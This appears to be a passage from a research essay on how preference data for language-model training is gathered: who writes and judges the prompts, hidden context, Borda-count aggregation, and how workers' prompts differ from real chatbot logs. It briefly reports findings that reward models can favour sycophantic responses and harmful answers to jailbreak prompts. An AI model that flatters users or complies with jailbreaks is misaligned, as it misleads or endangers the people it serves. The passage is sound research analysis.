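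Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) expanded the series to 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They took prompts from ShareGPT and from WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT, and recruited more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. Some were specialists in science, programming or particular languages. Three to five raters judged each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" for one to "much better" for the other, and explained their choice in a sentence or two.

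Wang and colleagues again kept the three judgments that agreed most and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. They took wide disagreement as a sign that the task was too subjective or that raters had missed something important. It could also mean that the raters had pictured different users. If two of three raters preferred the tenant's 60-word email and the third preferred the 140-word one, they would drop the pair, although the tenant herself had a clear preference. The weighted kappa after filtering was 0.89, but this describes only the remaining pairs.

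The company managing the raters may also have affected their answers. Scale AI's raters, who judged the general, science and programming prompts, often called one response better or much better than the other. Raters from Translated, who judged the prompts in other languages, gave more hedged answers. Wang and colleagues suggested that Scale AI may have trained its raters to be more decisive, but the prompts in other languages may also have been easier, so the responses differed less.

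Some developers now use a language model as the judge. *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes setting aside 10% of the prompts gathered for training on example answers. Several models responded to each prompt, and a language model scored the responses. Like the contractors, this judge did not write the prompt and has only its text to work from.

### What companies now disclose about their prompts

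For InstructGPT, OpenAI published how many prompts came from contractors and how many from customers at each stage of training. Leading companies now give much less detail. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI and Google for describing their training data very briefly in the 2025 documentation for GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content they used to train general-purpose models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, companies use the official template to state whether they trained on data from users' interactions with their products and, if so, which products. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* assessed 80 of these summaries and found vague and incomplete information.

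Anthropic can now potentially draw on many more users' prompts than it did for its early datasets. Its *Model Training Notice*, since withdrawn, listed conversations that users had submitted as feedback or agreed to share, and those flagged for breaking Anthropic's rules. Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage in AI model training* reports that, under terms effective September 2025, the company may train on Claude.ai conversations unless the user opts out.

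According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company used data from people's interactions with its products and may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, depending on users' settings. It also paid experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work. OpenAI doesn't say which data it used at each stage of training or how many prompts came from each source, so outsiders can't tell who wrote the prompts in its preference data or whether the same people judged the responses.

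## What the author knows and a stranger must guess

The tenant knew that her dispute might end up before a tribunal but didn't say so in her prompt. A contractor judging the two emails would have to guess, and a reward model would have only the text. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for such information, which affects people's judgments but isn't given to the model that learns from them.

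They write the value of an option as u(a, z), where a is what the reward model can see and z is the hidden context. For an assistant, a is a prompt x together with a response y, so the value becomes u(x, y, z). The author of the prompt knows z and picks response A over response B if

$$u(x, A, z) > u(x, B, z)$$

A third-party rater makes the same comparison but has to guess z, and the reward model scores each response without z as an input. Because this context is hidden, strangers can guess wrong, and the reward model has to merge the choices of people with different needs into a single score. Having authors judge their own prompts solves only the first problem.

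### A hundred people with the same prompt

Suppose 100 people each paste in much the same complaint to a landlord and ask the assistant to shorten it. They all see the same two emails. Sixty of them only want the repair and slightly prefer response A, the 60-word email. The other forty may go to a tribunal and need response B, the 140-word email, because it includes the dates of their earlier complaints.

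| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people who only want the repair | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40 people who need the dates | 0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 |

If the authors judge, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. The best-fitting score gap is ln(60/40), or about 0.41, in A's favour. If strangers judge and all assume the sender only wants the repair, they all choose A. No finite gap fits a unanimous choice perfectly, so A's lead keeps growing as long as training continues.

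A gets the higher score in both cases. An assistant that learns to produce the highest-scoring response will give everyone A, which is worth 0.60 on average, although B is worth 0.94. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures losses like this by dividing the best achievable average by the trained assistant's average, which here gives about 1.57.

The authors' choices do at least show that people want different things. A developer who noticed the 60/40 split could find out what the forty needed, whereas the strangers' choices give no reason to investigate. But the reward model can't distinguish the two groups unless the text gives some sign of the difference. If the forty had written "this may go to a tribunal" in their prompts, a reward model could learn to favour B for them and A for everyone else, and the average would rise to 1.00. Strangers could read that sentence too, so it would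 help under either design.

Authors have a bigger advantage over strangers when the clues are faint. For example, people preparing for a tribunal might be more likely to paste in drafts that quote the tenancy agreement. A stranger could easily miss this clue, but a reward model trained on thousands of authors' choices might learn it.

Strangers may also guess differently from one another. If 60 of them assume that the sender only wants the repair and 40 suspect a legal dispute, their choices will split exactly as the authors' did. A cautious stranger could even do better than the authors. Realising that the sender might need the dates, and that 80 extra words are little trouble to read, this stranger would pick B every time and so help to train an assistant that gives the better response on average.

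### How much a person cares

A choice between two responses gives a person who might lose a case without the dates the same influence as a person who mildly prefers a shorter email. PRISM's slider would record the difference. The sixty who prefer the shorter email might score A 100 and B 90, and the forty who need the dates might score A 1 and B 100. The averages would be about 60 for A and 94 for B, so a reward model trained to predict scores would favour B. Strangers who assume that the sender only wants the repair would score A 100 and B 90 every time, so the slider helps only if the person using it knows what is at stake.

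Adding a margin for strong preferences, as Meta does, could also reverse the result. Suppose the sixty mark their choice as barely better, which adds no margin, while the forty mark theirs as much better. B then gets the higher score if the forty's margin is above ln 3, or about 1.1.

But scores are harder to compare between people. Kirk and colleagues describe one participant who scores two responses 75 and 70, and another who scores them 5 and 20. The second participant may use the low end of the scale, or may come from a community that the models serve badly. Adjusting for each person's average also erases any real dissatisfaction. In PRISM, the adjustment did not change the ranking of models.

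Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried money as a common scale. They asked five people how much they would hypothetically pay to replace the worse of two responses with the better one, for more than 25,000 pairs from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena. In one pair, one response fully explained common data structures and the other gave only the error code "#NAME?". The improvement was worth 6.34. In another pair, both responses were accurate but one was more formal and informative, and the improvement was worth 0.13.

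A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained only on choices. The raters reported that naming an amount took about 6 to 10% longer. But they were judging other people's prompts, so the amounts reflect what a stranger thinks an improvement is worth. A stranger would probably offer very little for the dates in the tenant's email.

### How a reward model combines different needs

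Siththaranjan and colleagues worked out how standard training combines the choices of people whose hidden context differs. They proved that it ranks responses by their Borda count, a rule from the study of voting. Up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the order, the Borda count of a response is its average chance of winning against the other responses:

$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

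Here n is the number of responses. The proof assumes that data is unlimited, every pair is compared equally often, and the reward model can give any response any score.

With two responses, the Borda count gives the same winner as a majority vote. With three, the winner can depend on what the third one is. Suppose the assistant also offers response C, a rambling 200-word email that includes the dates. The sixty rank the emails A, B, C, and the forty rank them B, C, A.

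| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now gets the highest score, about 0.3 above A's, so an assistant trained on the authors' choices would send B. If strangers judged instead and assumed that everyone wanted only the repair, A would win every comparison and the assistant would send A. Having the authors judge raises the average value here from 0.60 to 0.94.

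This improvement depends on the forty preferring C to A. If everyone had preferred A to C, A would have won by 80% to 70%. The sixty could also restore A's lead by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences, although paid workers may not know or care how a developer will combine their choices.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the Borda winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and B fits this description. B wins even though a majority prefers A to each of the other emails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this possibility among the known failures of the Borda count. Here it leads to a better result, because B has a higher average value than A, but *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example in which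 the most valuable option loses under the Borda count.

The forty people's strong need counts for little because the Borda count uses only a response's rank among the alternatives. They rank A last whether it is useless to them or almost as good as C. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with an imaginary assistant for college applicants. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. After training on its users' feedback, the assistant mentions the grant less often. Even though these users judge responses to their own questions, the students who most need the information become less likely to get it.

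No algorithm can solve this from comparisons alone. Suppose the sixty valued A at 1.0 and B at 0.1, while the forty valued A at 0.9 and B at 1.0. The choices would still split 60/40, but A would be worth 0.96 on average and B 0.46. An algorithm given only the choices must return the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this result. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves a similar one for as few as two types of user, when the data contains no information about who made each choice. PRISM includes such information, but Anthropic's public data does not.

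Siththaranjan and colleagues show that standard training still ranks responses correctly if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response. The boiler emails don't meet this condition because A's value varies between 0 and 1.0 while B's barely changes.

A split may also have little to do with differing needs. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) asks whether disagreement reflects lasting differences between people or indifference that a forced choice conceals. The 60/40 split would also appear if 20 people preferred A and the other 80 didn't care and picked at random. In that case, A would be the right response to send. Letting raters declare a tie would help distinguish these cases.

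### Looking for hidden context in Anthropic's data

Siththaranjan and colleagues also built reward models that estimate a range of values for each response instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each response a mean, μ, and a standard deviation, σ, and predicts choices with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

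Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, the predicted chance that A wins is 92%. If both standard deviations are 2, the chance falls to 64%. A large standard deviation therefore suggests that a response's value depends on something the text leaves out.

The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data, in which workers judged helpfulness in some conversations and harmfulness in others. Mixing the two sets without labels turns the worker's instruction into hidden context. The statistic r² estimates how much of the variation in value the text can explain. The last two columns of the table come from ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The jailbreak prompts were designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful response.

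| Training data | r² | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak prompt | Predicted workers' choices about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The drop in r² for the mixed data shows that the method can detect a large piece of hidden context even when that context isn't supplied. Another version of the model gave much lower values in the same order (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so the 0.89 doesn't show that hidden context accounts for only 11% of the variation in helpfulness. The method also can't distinguish a worker's unstated needs from carelessness or unusual taste.

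Knowing the range can still be useful. When the researchers scored each response near the bottom of its range, the second version rated the harmful response higher on only 13.4% of the jailbreak prompts. It predicted workers' choices about helpfulness 66.2% of the time, slightly less than the ordinary model. A similar rule might favour the tenant's longer email, since its value varies less from person to person.

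### Guessing at a customer's purpose

OpenAI's contractors had to guess what a customer wanted and where people would read the response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that they couldn't see that context. It describes the model's target as "the inferred user intention", which OpenAI chose for simplicity.

OpenAI dropped its question about potential harm because contractors could only guess how a response would be used, especially when the prompt came from the Playground rather than a finished product. The narrower questions that replaced it, such as whether a response contains violent content, depend much less on context the contractors couldn't see. But they don't measure harm itself, since a fight scene for a thriller contains violence and probably harms nobody, and a polite email could be part of a fraud.

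OpenAI also recognised that its contractors' preferences reflected their instructions, the company that issued those instructions and being paid for the work. It warned that following the average contractor's preference may be wrong when contractors disagree, and suggested giving more weight to contractors from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group. To do this, a developer would have to know whom the text affects, which the prompt may not reveal.

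For the more recent *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators read difficult prompts, wrote a sentence guessing what each user was trying to do, and judged how harmful the request was. When the researchers reduced these judgments to safe or harmful, agreement between annotators was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.55). The judgments matched the prompts' labels in an existing safety dataset 72% of the time, and most of the mismatches involved prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Even perfect agreement wouldn't have shown that the annotators were right, because nobody asked the people who wrote the prompts what they had meant.

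### Different people, same prompt

PRISM gives some idea of how differently prompt authors score nearly the same text. Kirk and colleagues grouped near-identical opening prompts that had received near-identical responses. Their strictest setting produced 124 groups, and the highest and lowest scores in a group were 36.3 points apart on average on the 100-point scale.

In 40 cases, different participants scored exactly the same response to exactly the same prompt. The average gap between their scores was 35.4 points. Three people asked whether God exists and received the answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Eight people typed "hello" and received the same offer of help, and their scores ranged from 21 to 100.

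When one participant scored the same response to the same prompt more than once, the average gap was only 5.8 points and the median was 1. This suggests that much of the difference between people's scores is real. But in nearly all these cases, two related models had given identical answers to a single prompt, so the participant could see both and score them alike. The gap probably understates how much a person's scores would vary from day to day.

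Kirk and colleagues' participants chose their own prompts, so the people who asked the same thing aren't a random sample. The largest groups are greetings, where it's hard to see what need could justify a 79-point gap in scores, and some people may just give higher scores than others. The questions about religion are better evidence of hidden context. A believer and an atheist can want different answers to the same three-word question, and then a stranger's single judgment can't match both preferences.

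### Does the author know best?

The case for letting authors judge assumes that they have a need and can tell which response meets it. But a paid worker may have invented the need a minute earlier. If the worker has no landlord, boiler or tribunal to worry about, z is whatever they imagine, and it may change from one response to the next. They'll never have to send the email, so they could easily choose the one that merely sounds better.

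Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many recorded judgments don't express a settled preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions about subjects on which they had no real opinion. In PRISM, they found that one participant had scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave 87 and later 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

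Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a participant gave identical content different scores. They judged that the participant had no real preference in 25 of them and had formed one on the spot in 14. We can't infer from these proportions how common the problem is, because the researchers selected cases with a gap of at least 15 points. In a broader set of 683 pairs of very similar prompts and responses, about one in five had a gap that large. The researchers accept that people often have stable preferences when one response is clearly better.

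Authors can also be wrong about facts. Suppose the tenant believes the law gives her landlord 24 hours to repair a boiler, when it actually gives him longer. One response repeats her deadline and the other corrects it. She knows better than anyone what she wants the email to achieve, but she may prefer the response that agrees with her. A stranger who knows the law would choose the correction. A stranger who doesn't know the law has no belief to defend and might look it up, though neither authors nor strangers help with errors they can't detect.

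A prompt's author can penalise an answer for accepting a false premise only if they know the premise is false. When OpenAI asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, the model offered several theories. A worker who writes such a question as a test knows that the premise is absurd, but a person who sincerely holds a mistaken belief doesn't know that it is wrong. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT accepted false premises because its training data contained few prompts with them.

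People may also want things that are bad for them. Kirk and colleagues give the example of participants who want models to seem human despite evidence that this can cause harm. They later found that participants gave higher ratings to more sycophantic responses, which raises the same concern.

Even an author with a real need and accurate beliefs usually judges a response before using it, so the tenant has to predict whether the landlord will act on the email and whether a tribunal will care about the dates. She can predict this better than a stranger because she knows the landlord and the history of the dispute, and because a bad choice will harm her. A paid worker who makes up the same request has neither that knowledge nor that stake in the outcome, which is one reason to collect judgments from people who needed the answer.

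## How workers' prompts differ from real chatbot use

Few researchers have measured workers' and users' prompts in the same way, so most comparisons combine figures from separate studies, which may cover different years or define a topic differently.

In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) made one of the broadest direct comparisons. They collected about a million conversations by offering free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models on a public website, and measured them alongside five other datasets. A turn is one message from the user and the response to it. The last column gives the share of users' messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged as toxic, a label that covers sexual, violent and hateful text.

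| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Average user message (tokens) | Turns per conversation | Languages | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Assistant | Volunteers, for the dataset | 33 | 2.3 | 11 | 0.53% |
| Dolly | Experts, for the dataset | 110 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.00% |
| Alpaca | A language model | 20 | 1.0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users who shared their conversations | 94 | 3.5 | 41 | 0.16% |
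| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Visitors to Chatbot Arena and a related demo | 70 | 2.0 | 65 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Visitors to the free website | 296 | 2.5 | 68 | 6.05% |

Contributors to Open Assistant and Dolly weren't paid to talk to a model and judge its responses, so these datasets are only stand-ins for Anthropic's data and PRISM. But they do show what people write when the purpose is to build a dataset.

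Zhao and colleagues also tested whether one dataset includes the kinds of prompts found in another. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 on each dataset and measured how well it predicted the opening prompts in the others. The copy trained on WildChat predicted Open Assistant's prompts better than any other copy except the one trained on Open Assistant itself, though WildChat's size may have helped. On a map that placed similar prompts close together, a sample from WildChat overlapped almost completely with each of the other datasets and filled areas that they left empty. People who write prompts for a dataset therefore seem to choose things that users also ask. But the map can't show whether the two groups write each kind of prompt equally often, so their prompt distributions may still be very different.

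### Public logs as a standard

WildChat's users didn't need an account, but they had to agree to let researchers record and publish their conversations. *Trust No Bot* (2024) suggests that this arrangement may have attracted people with sensitive or disallowed tasks. Knowing they were being recorded may also have made some people more careful. About a quarter of users' IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT.

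LMSYS-Chat-1M has a different bias because many of its users had come to compare models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems* (2026) describes the dataset's conversations as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start. Use also varies by site. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of WildChat conversations in which people generated prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and a cluster of LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations about chemistry.

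Two logs of real use can differ from each other as much as a log differs from a crowd-written dataset. *Search Arena* (2025) compares WildChat with conversations on a site where the models could search the web. WildChat's prompts were on average about ten times as long as those on the search site, which the researchers attributed to people using search for different purposes.

Business traffic is different again, because a company that builds a model into a product may wrap each user's text in the same fixed instructions. The InstructGPT data came from the Playground, so its figures don't represent finished products or today's consumer chat.

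Two newer sources avoid some of these problems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, classified ordinary ChatGPT messages. The study covered more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI*.

Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Bowling with ChatGPT*, asked 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories under European data-protection law and donate them. The histories contain about 826,000 turns from December 2022 to January 2026. Most donors would have written their prompts without expecting a researcher to read them. They were heavy users, though, because the study required at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through Prolific,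 which also supplied PRISM's participants, so the two datasets allow a rough comparison of how similar people use chatbots on their own time and in a paid task.

### Topic and task

The oldest detailed breakdown comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. OpenAI's contractors sorted the prompts for the InstructGPT reward model, about 80% of which came from customers, into ten uses:

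| Use | Share of prompts | Median length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Generation, such as writing a story | 45.6% | 52 |
| Open questions, answered from general knowledge | 12.4% | 18 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | 36 |
| Chat | 8.4% | 240 |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | 99 |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | 284 |
| Classification | 3.5% | 124 |
| Other | 3.5% | 72 |
| Closed questions, answered from a supplied text | 2.6% | 166 |
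| Extracting information from a text | 1.9% | 149 |

At the time, researchers mostly tested language models on tasks with short, checkable answers, such as classification. Such tasks made up only a small part of what these customers wanted. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (Ouyang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found a similar mismatch in a large collection of conversations with GPT models. Users often asked for help with design and planning, which standard benchmarks largely neglected. Both findings concern researchers' tests, not paid workers' prompts, but they show that specialists can misjudge what people will ask.

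Chatterji and colleagues found that practical guidance, seeking information, and writing made up nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, while programming was a relatively small share. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, the study found that practical guidance accounted for about 29% of use, and tutoring alone for about 10% of messages. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24%, while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% of use, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in beSpacific's *How People Use ChatGPT*.

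In WildChat, by contrast, writing help and creative writing made up 61.9% of a sample of 1,000 conversations, and coding made up 6.7%. Part of the gap may be due to the two studies defining their categories separately. Karnam and colleagues note that Anthropic's analysis of Claude use found similar trends to OpenAI's but more coding, which they think is probably because Claude is good at it. A worker's prompts could therefore resemble real use of one assistant but not another.

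Food was prominent in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Chehbouni and colleagues don't give comparable shares for its topics, but "oregano" and "squash" were among the words that distinguished these conversations from the red-team ones. Ordinary users also ask for practical guidance or information about cooking, but the most common topics in the donated ChatGPT histories were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%). These are separate studies done several years apart, but the difference is what one would expect of a paid task, because a worker who needs a topic quickly can ask about food without describing a medical problem or a debt.

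PRISM gives stronger evidence that the task shapes the topic, because participants worked under three different instructions. Kirk and colleagues converted each opening prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and grouped prompts with similar numbers. This produced 22 topics covering 70% of the prompts, while the other 30% fitted none of them. They then estimated how the instruction and the participant's background affected the chance of each topic:

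- In conversations about something controversial, participants more often raised abortion, the Israel–Palestine conflict, and gender and LGBTQ+ identity.
- In conversations about their values, they more often raised relationships, job searches and religion.
- When they could talk about anything, they leaned towards popular culture, recipes and travel.

Climate change was the only topic with no significant link to the instruction. Participants' backgrounds were less consistently linked to the topics they raised. After Kirk and colleagues accounted for the instruction, 11% of their estimates for demographic groups were significant. For example, older people raised elections and travel more often than younger people, and participants born in the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region.

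Kirk and colleagues also asked participants what they ordinarily used language models for. The most common answers were research overviews (49%), professional work (37%), creative writing (31%) and programming (27%). Even the participants' unguided conversations leaned towards lighter subjects than these. The comparison is loose because the survey counted people and the clustering counted prompts, but both covered the same group. It suggests that removing the instruction about topics doesn't make a paid task resemble ordinary use, perhaps because participants on a research site don't have a work task, such as a spreadsheet or report, in front of them.

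### Length and pasted text

Users' prompts look much longer in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, averaging 296 tokens in WildChat and 33 in Open Assistant. However, some very long messages heavily raise the WildChat average, which has a standard deviation of about 1,600 tokens. Users' prompts in LMSYS-Chat-1M average 70 tokens, much closer to the Open Assistant average.

In OpenAI's direct comparison, however, contractors' prompts were typically longer than customers'. Among the prompts for which contractors wrote example answers, the median length was 324 tokens for contractors' prompts and 67 for customers'. Many of the contractors' prompts included worked examples. The length of a worker's prompt therefore depends largely on the assignment.

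Length also doesn't show how much of a prompt someone pasted in. In the InstructGPT data, a typical summarisation prompt was about 16 times as long as a typical open question, presumably because it included the text to summarise. OpenAI also recorded which prompts were "closed domain", meaning that the answer should draw only on the information supplied. The share was 27.4% among the training prompts for example answers and 19.4% among those for the reward model. The first set of prompts came mostly from contractors and the second mostly from customers, so contractors evidently could supply material when the task called for it.

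The text workers supplied may still have differed from what real users supply. The tenant pastes in an email she wrote, with her own dates and grievances. A worker without such a document has to invent one or copy something from the internet, as Anthropic suggested to its workers. Token counts can't distinguish these cases, and none of these studies measured how much of the pasted text was the writer's own.

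### Number of turns

On average, paid conversations seem about as long as those in public logs. PRISM's conversations averaged 3.4 turns and Anthropic's 3.0 by Meta's count, compared with 2.5 in WildChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. These figures come from separate studies, and they don't show how the spread of conversation lengths differs.

About 59% of WildChat's conversations ended after one turn. PRISM's instructions required a follow-up, so participants who got everything they needed from the first response had to think of something else to say. Participants also had little reason to continue for long, because they had to fit six conversations into a task of about 70 minutes.

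The donated ChatGPT conversations averaged 6.0 turns. Karnam and colleagues compared them with a later version of WildChat, whose 4.7 million conversations averaged 1.7 turns. The average was 2.6 for a sample of 300 WildChat users who met the same activity requirements as the donors. The donors' conversations lasted 16.6 hours on average from start to finish, compared with 0.4 hours for the active WildChat users, which suggests that donors sometimes returned to a conversation much later. The donated conversations also varied far more in number of turns than those in PRISM, with a standard deviation of 17.8 compared with 1.6.

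Paid conversations therefore lack both quick single questions and long projects. A tenant in a dispute with a landlord might return to the same conversation when the landlord replies and again before the hearing, but a worker who finishes the task in one sitting has no new events to report.

The assistant's behaviour also affects the number of turns. Karnam and colleagues found that donors followed at least one of ChatGPT's suggestions in about 11% of conversations at the start of the period and almost 50% by the end, with a marked increase after GPT-4o was released. Even an accurate sample of conversations from 2023 would miss many of these exchanges.

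### Language

Differences in language come mostly from recruitment. Zhao and colleagues found that English made up 53% of turns in WildChat and 56% in Open Assistant. The next most common languages were Chinese (13%) and Russian (12%) in WildChat, and Spanish (18%) and Russian (10%) in Open Assistant. A crowd can evidently write in many languages if a project admits people who speak them.

The best-known preference datasets are mostly in English. PRISM accepted only English speakers, and Anthropic recruited its Mechanical Turk workers in the United States. OpenAI collected prompts from customers, but they didn't add much language variety. A language classifier labelled about 96% of the whole InstructGPT dataset as English, and OpenAI thought the true figure might be 99% or more. ShareGPT's turns are 92% English.

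Counting languages also doesn't show how people use them. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) notes that WildChat includes code-switching, in which a person moves between languages. A project that recruits separate groups of workers for each language could easily leave out code-switching.

### Missing detail

People who write prompts for a living might be expected to include more of what the assistant needs to know than a user who types only "Make this shorter." The InstructGPT data offers some support for this. Contractors marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous, compared with 5.1% of the prompts for example answers. Customers wrote 80% of the first set and 11% of the second, and contractors wrote the rest. If each group wrote ambiguous prompts at the same rate in both sets, about 9% of customers' prompts and 5% of contractors' prompts were ambiguous.

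This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed the labels during the project and contractors didn't apply every label to every prompt. It also relies on contractors judging strangers' prompts. They can mark "start with where" as unclear, but might not notice that the tenant's clear request leaves out the tribunal.

*Templated or fully synthetic* (Chalkidis, 2026) reports a small experiment that found a larger difference between real and artificial prompts. It compared political prompts from public chat logs with prompts written by a language model and prompts made by inserting topics into fixed templates. Two people tried to identify whether each prompt asked for help with writing, for information or for an opinion. Their agreement with the intended category was 0.49 for real prompts, 0.60 for templates and 0.82 for the model's prompts, where 1 is a perfect match.

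Nearly all the difficulty came from requests for information or opinions. The two people scored 0.97 on real requests for writing help. Nobody could ask the original users what they wanted, so a language model assigned the "intended" category for real prompts and Chalkidis checked it. The low score therefore shows that readers disagreed about what the users wanted, but it doesn't show which reader was right.

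### Repetition

Chatbot users repeat their own prompts and each other's. In WildChat, Zhao and colleagues found exact copies of well-known jailbreak prompts, which people had apparently taken from the internet. The seven most prominent appeared nearly 10,000 times, and one of them was sent 3,903 times by only 211 users.

It is harder to say whether workers repeat themselves less. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* (2025) reports that a final check for duplicates and unsuitable lengths reduced 22,850 English prompts from Open Assistant to 22,079. At most 3.4% were therefore removed as duplicates at that stage, but the survey's procedure isn't comparable with Zhao and colleagues' count of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI removed near-duplicates from the prompts of InstructGPT's customers, so their original rate of repetition can't be calculated from the published figures.

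### Sexual and abusive content

In Zhao and colleagues' direct comparison, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of users' messages in WildChat as toxic, about 11 times the rate in Open Assistant (0.53%). The measured rate depends on the tool. A second classifier flagged 8.12% of WildChat's user messages, and both tools flagged only 3.73%. In manual checks, most of the messages flagged by just one tool were toxic.

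OpenAI's figures show a similar pattern. Contractors marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, but only 0.9% of the prompts used for example answers, most of which were prompts that contractors had written. Kirk and colleagues put toxicity in PRISM at 0.06%, although a third of its conversations were supposed to be about something controversial. Paid workers who know that researchers will read their messages have good reasons to avoid writing anything offensive.

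WildChat may overstate how common such messages are in ordinary use, for the reasons *Trust No Bot* gives. ShareGPT's 0.16% is probably too low, because people choose which conversations to share.

Red-team data adds harmful prompts, but not necessarily the kinds that users send. In WildChat, 88.5% of the flagged user messages were sexual. Chehbouni and colleagues sorted Anthropic's red-team prompts into ten groups, and only one was sexual content, alongside others such as theft, drugs, privacy, violence, racist language and harmful pranks. The studies measured different things, but a worker trying to provoke any harmful response has a different aim from a user who wants an erotic story.

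### When a language model writes the worker's prompt

Paid workers who run out of ideas for prompts can now ask a chatbot. Kirk and colleagues discouraged PRISM's participants from using language models to write their survey answers, so they evidently considered this a risk. There seems to be no published estimate of how often workers use chatbots when writing prompts for preference data. Anthropic's early workers had fewer opportunities to do so, because Anthropic published the data they produced before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

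Reviewers might not notice when a prompt was written by a language model. In another part of Chalkidis's experiment, three people saw 120 sets of three political prompts: one real, one written by a language model and one made from a template. They ranked the prompts in each set by how likely a real person was to have typed them, with ties allowed. Real prompts received 39.2% of first places, the language model's 36.1% and templates 24.7%. The model had unusually good guidance, including detailed instructions and 20 real prompts to imitate. The three people also agreed only weakly with one another, so the small gap between real prompts and the model's may partly reflect how hard the task was.

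Prompts that look realistic individually can still form an unrealistic dataset. Chalkidis's model wrote prompts whose purpose was easier to identify than that of real ones, so a dataset of such prompts could contain too few unclear requests. Templates, which supplied about half the prompts in the first HelpSteer dataset, had the additional problem of being easier to recognise.

The gap is clearer when a language model plays the user for a whole conversation. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 of these simulated users in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*. They extracted the user's goal from each of several thousand WildChat conversations and had a simulated user pursue it with an assistant. Another language model described how each real or simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave background and responded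 to answers. The researchers grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group.

They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical. Between two sets of real users with similar goals, the divergence was 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. Between real users and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the closest simulators, it was 0.246 for coding and 0.466 for writing. A smaller model trained to imitate users did better on writing, at 0.411, but its training data overlapped with the test. Simulators were better at imitating how people make requests and supply context than at imitating their style and how they respond during a conversation.

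These simulators started with real people's goals. A worker who asked a chatbot for ideas would have it invent the goals too, so its choice of tasks could also differ from real users'. The simulators also wrote every message, while a worker might use a chatbot only for the opening prompt and write the follow-ups themselves.

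## What a mismatch in prompts does to the trained model

Paid workers seem to ask about food more often than ordinary users do, and about health or money less often. A reward model trained on workers' prompts will therefore have to score responses to many requests of kinds that were rare in its training data.

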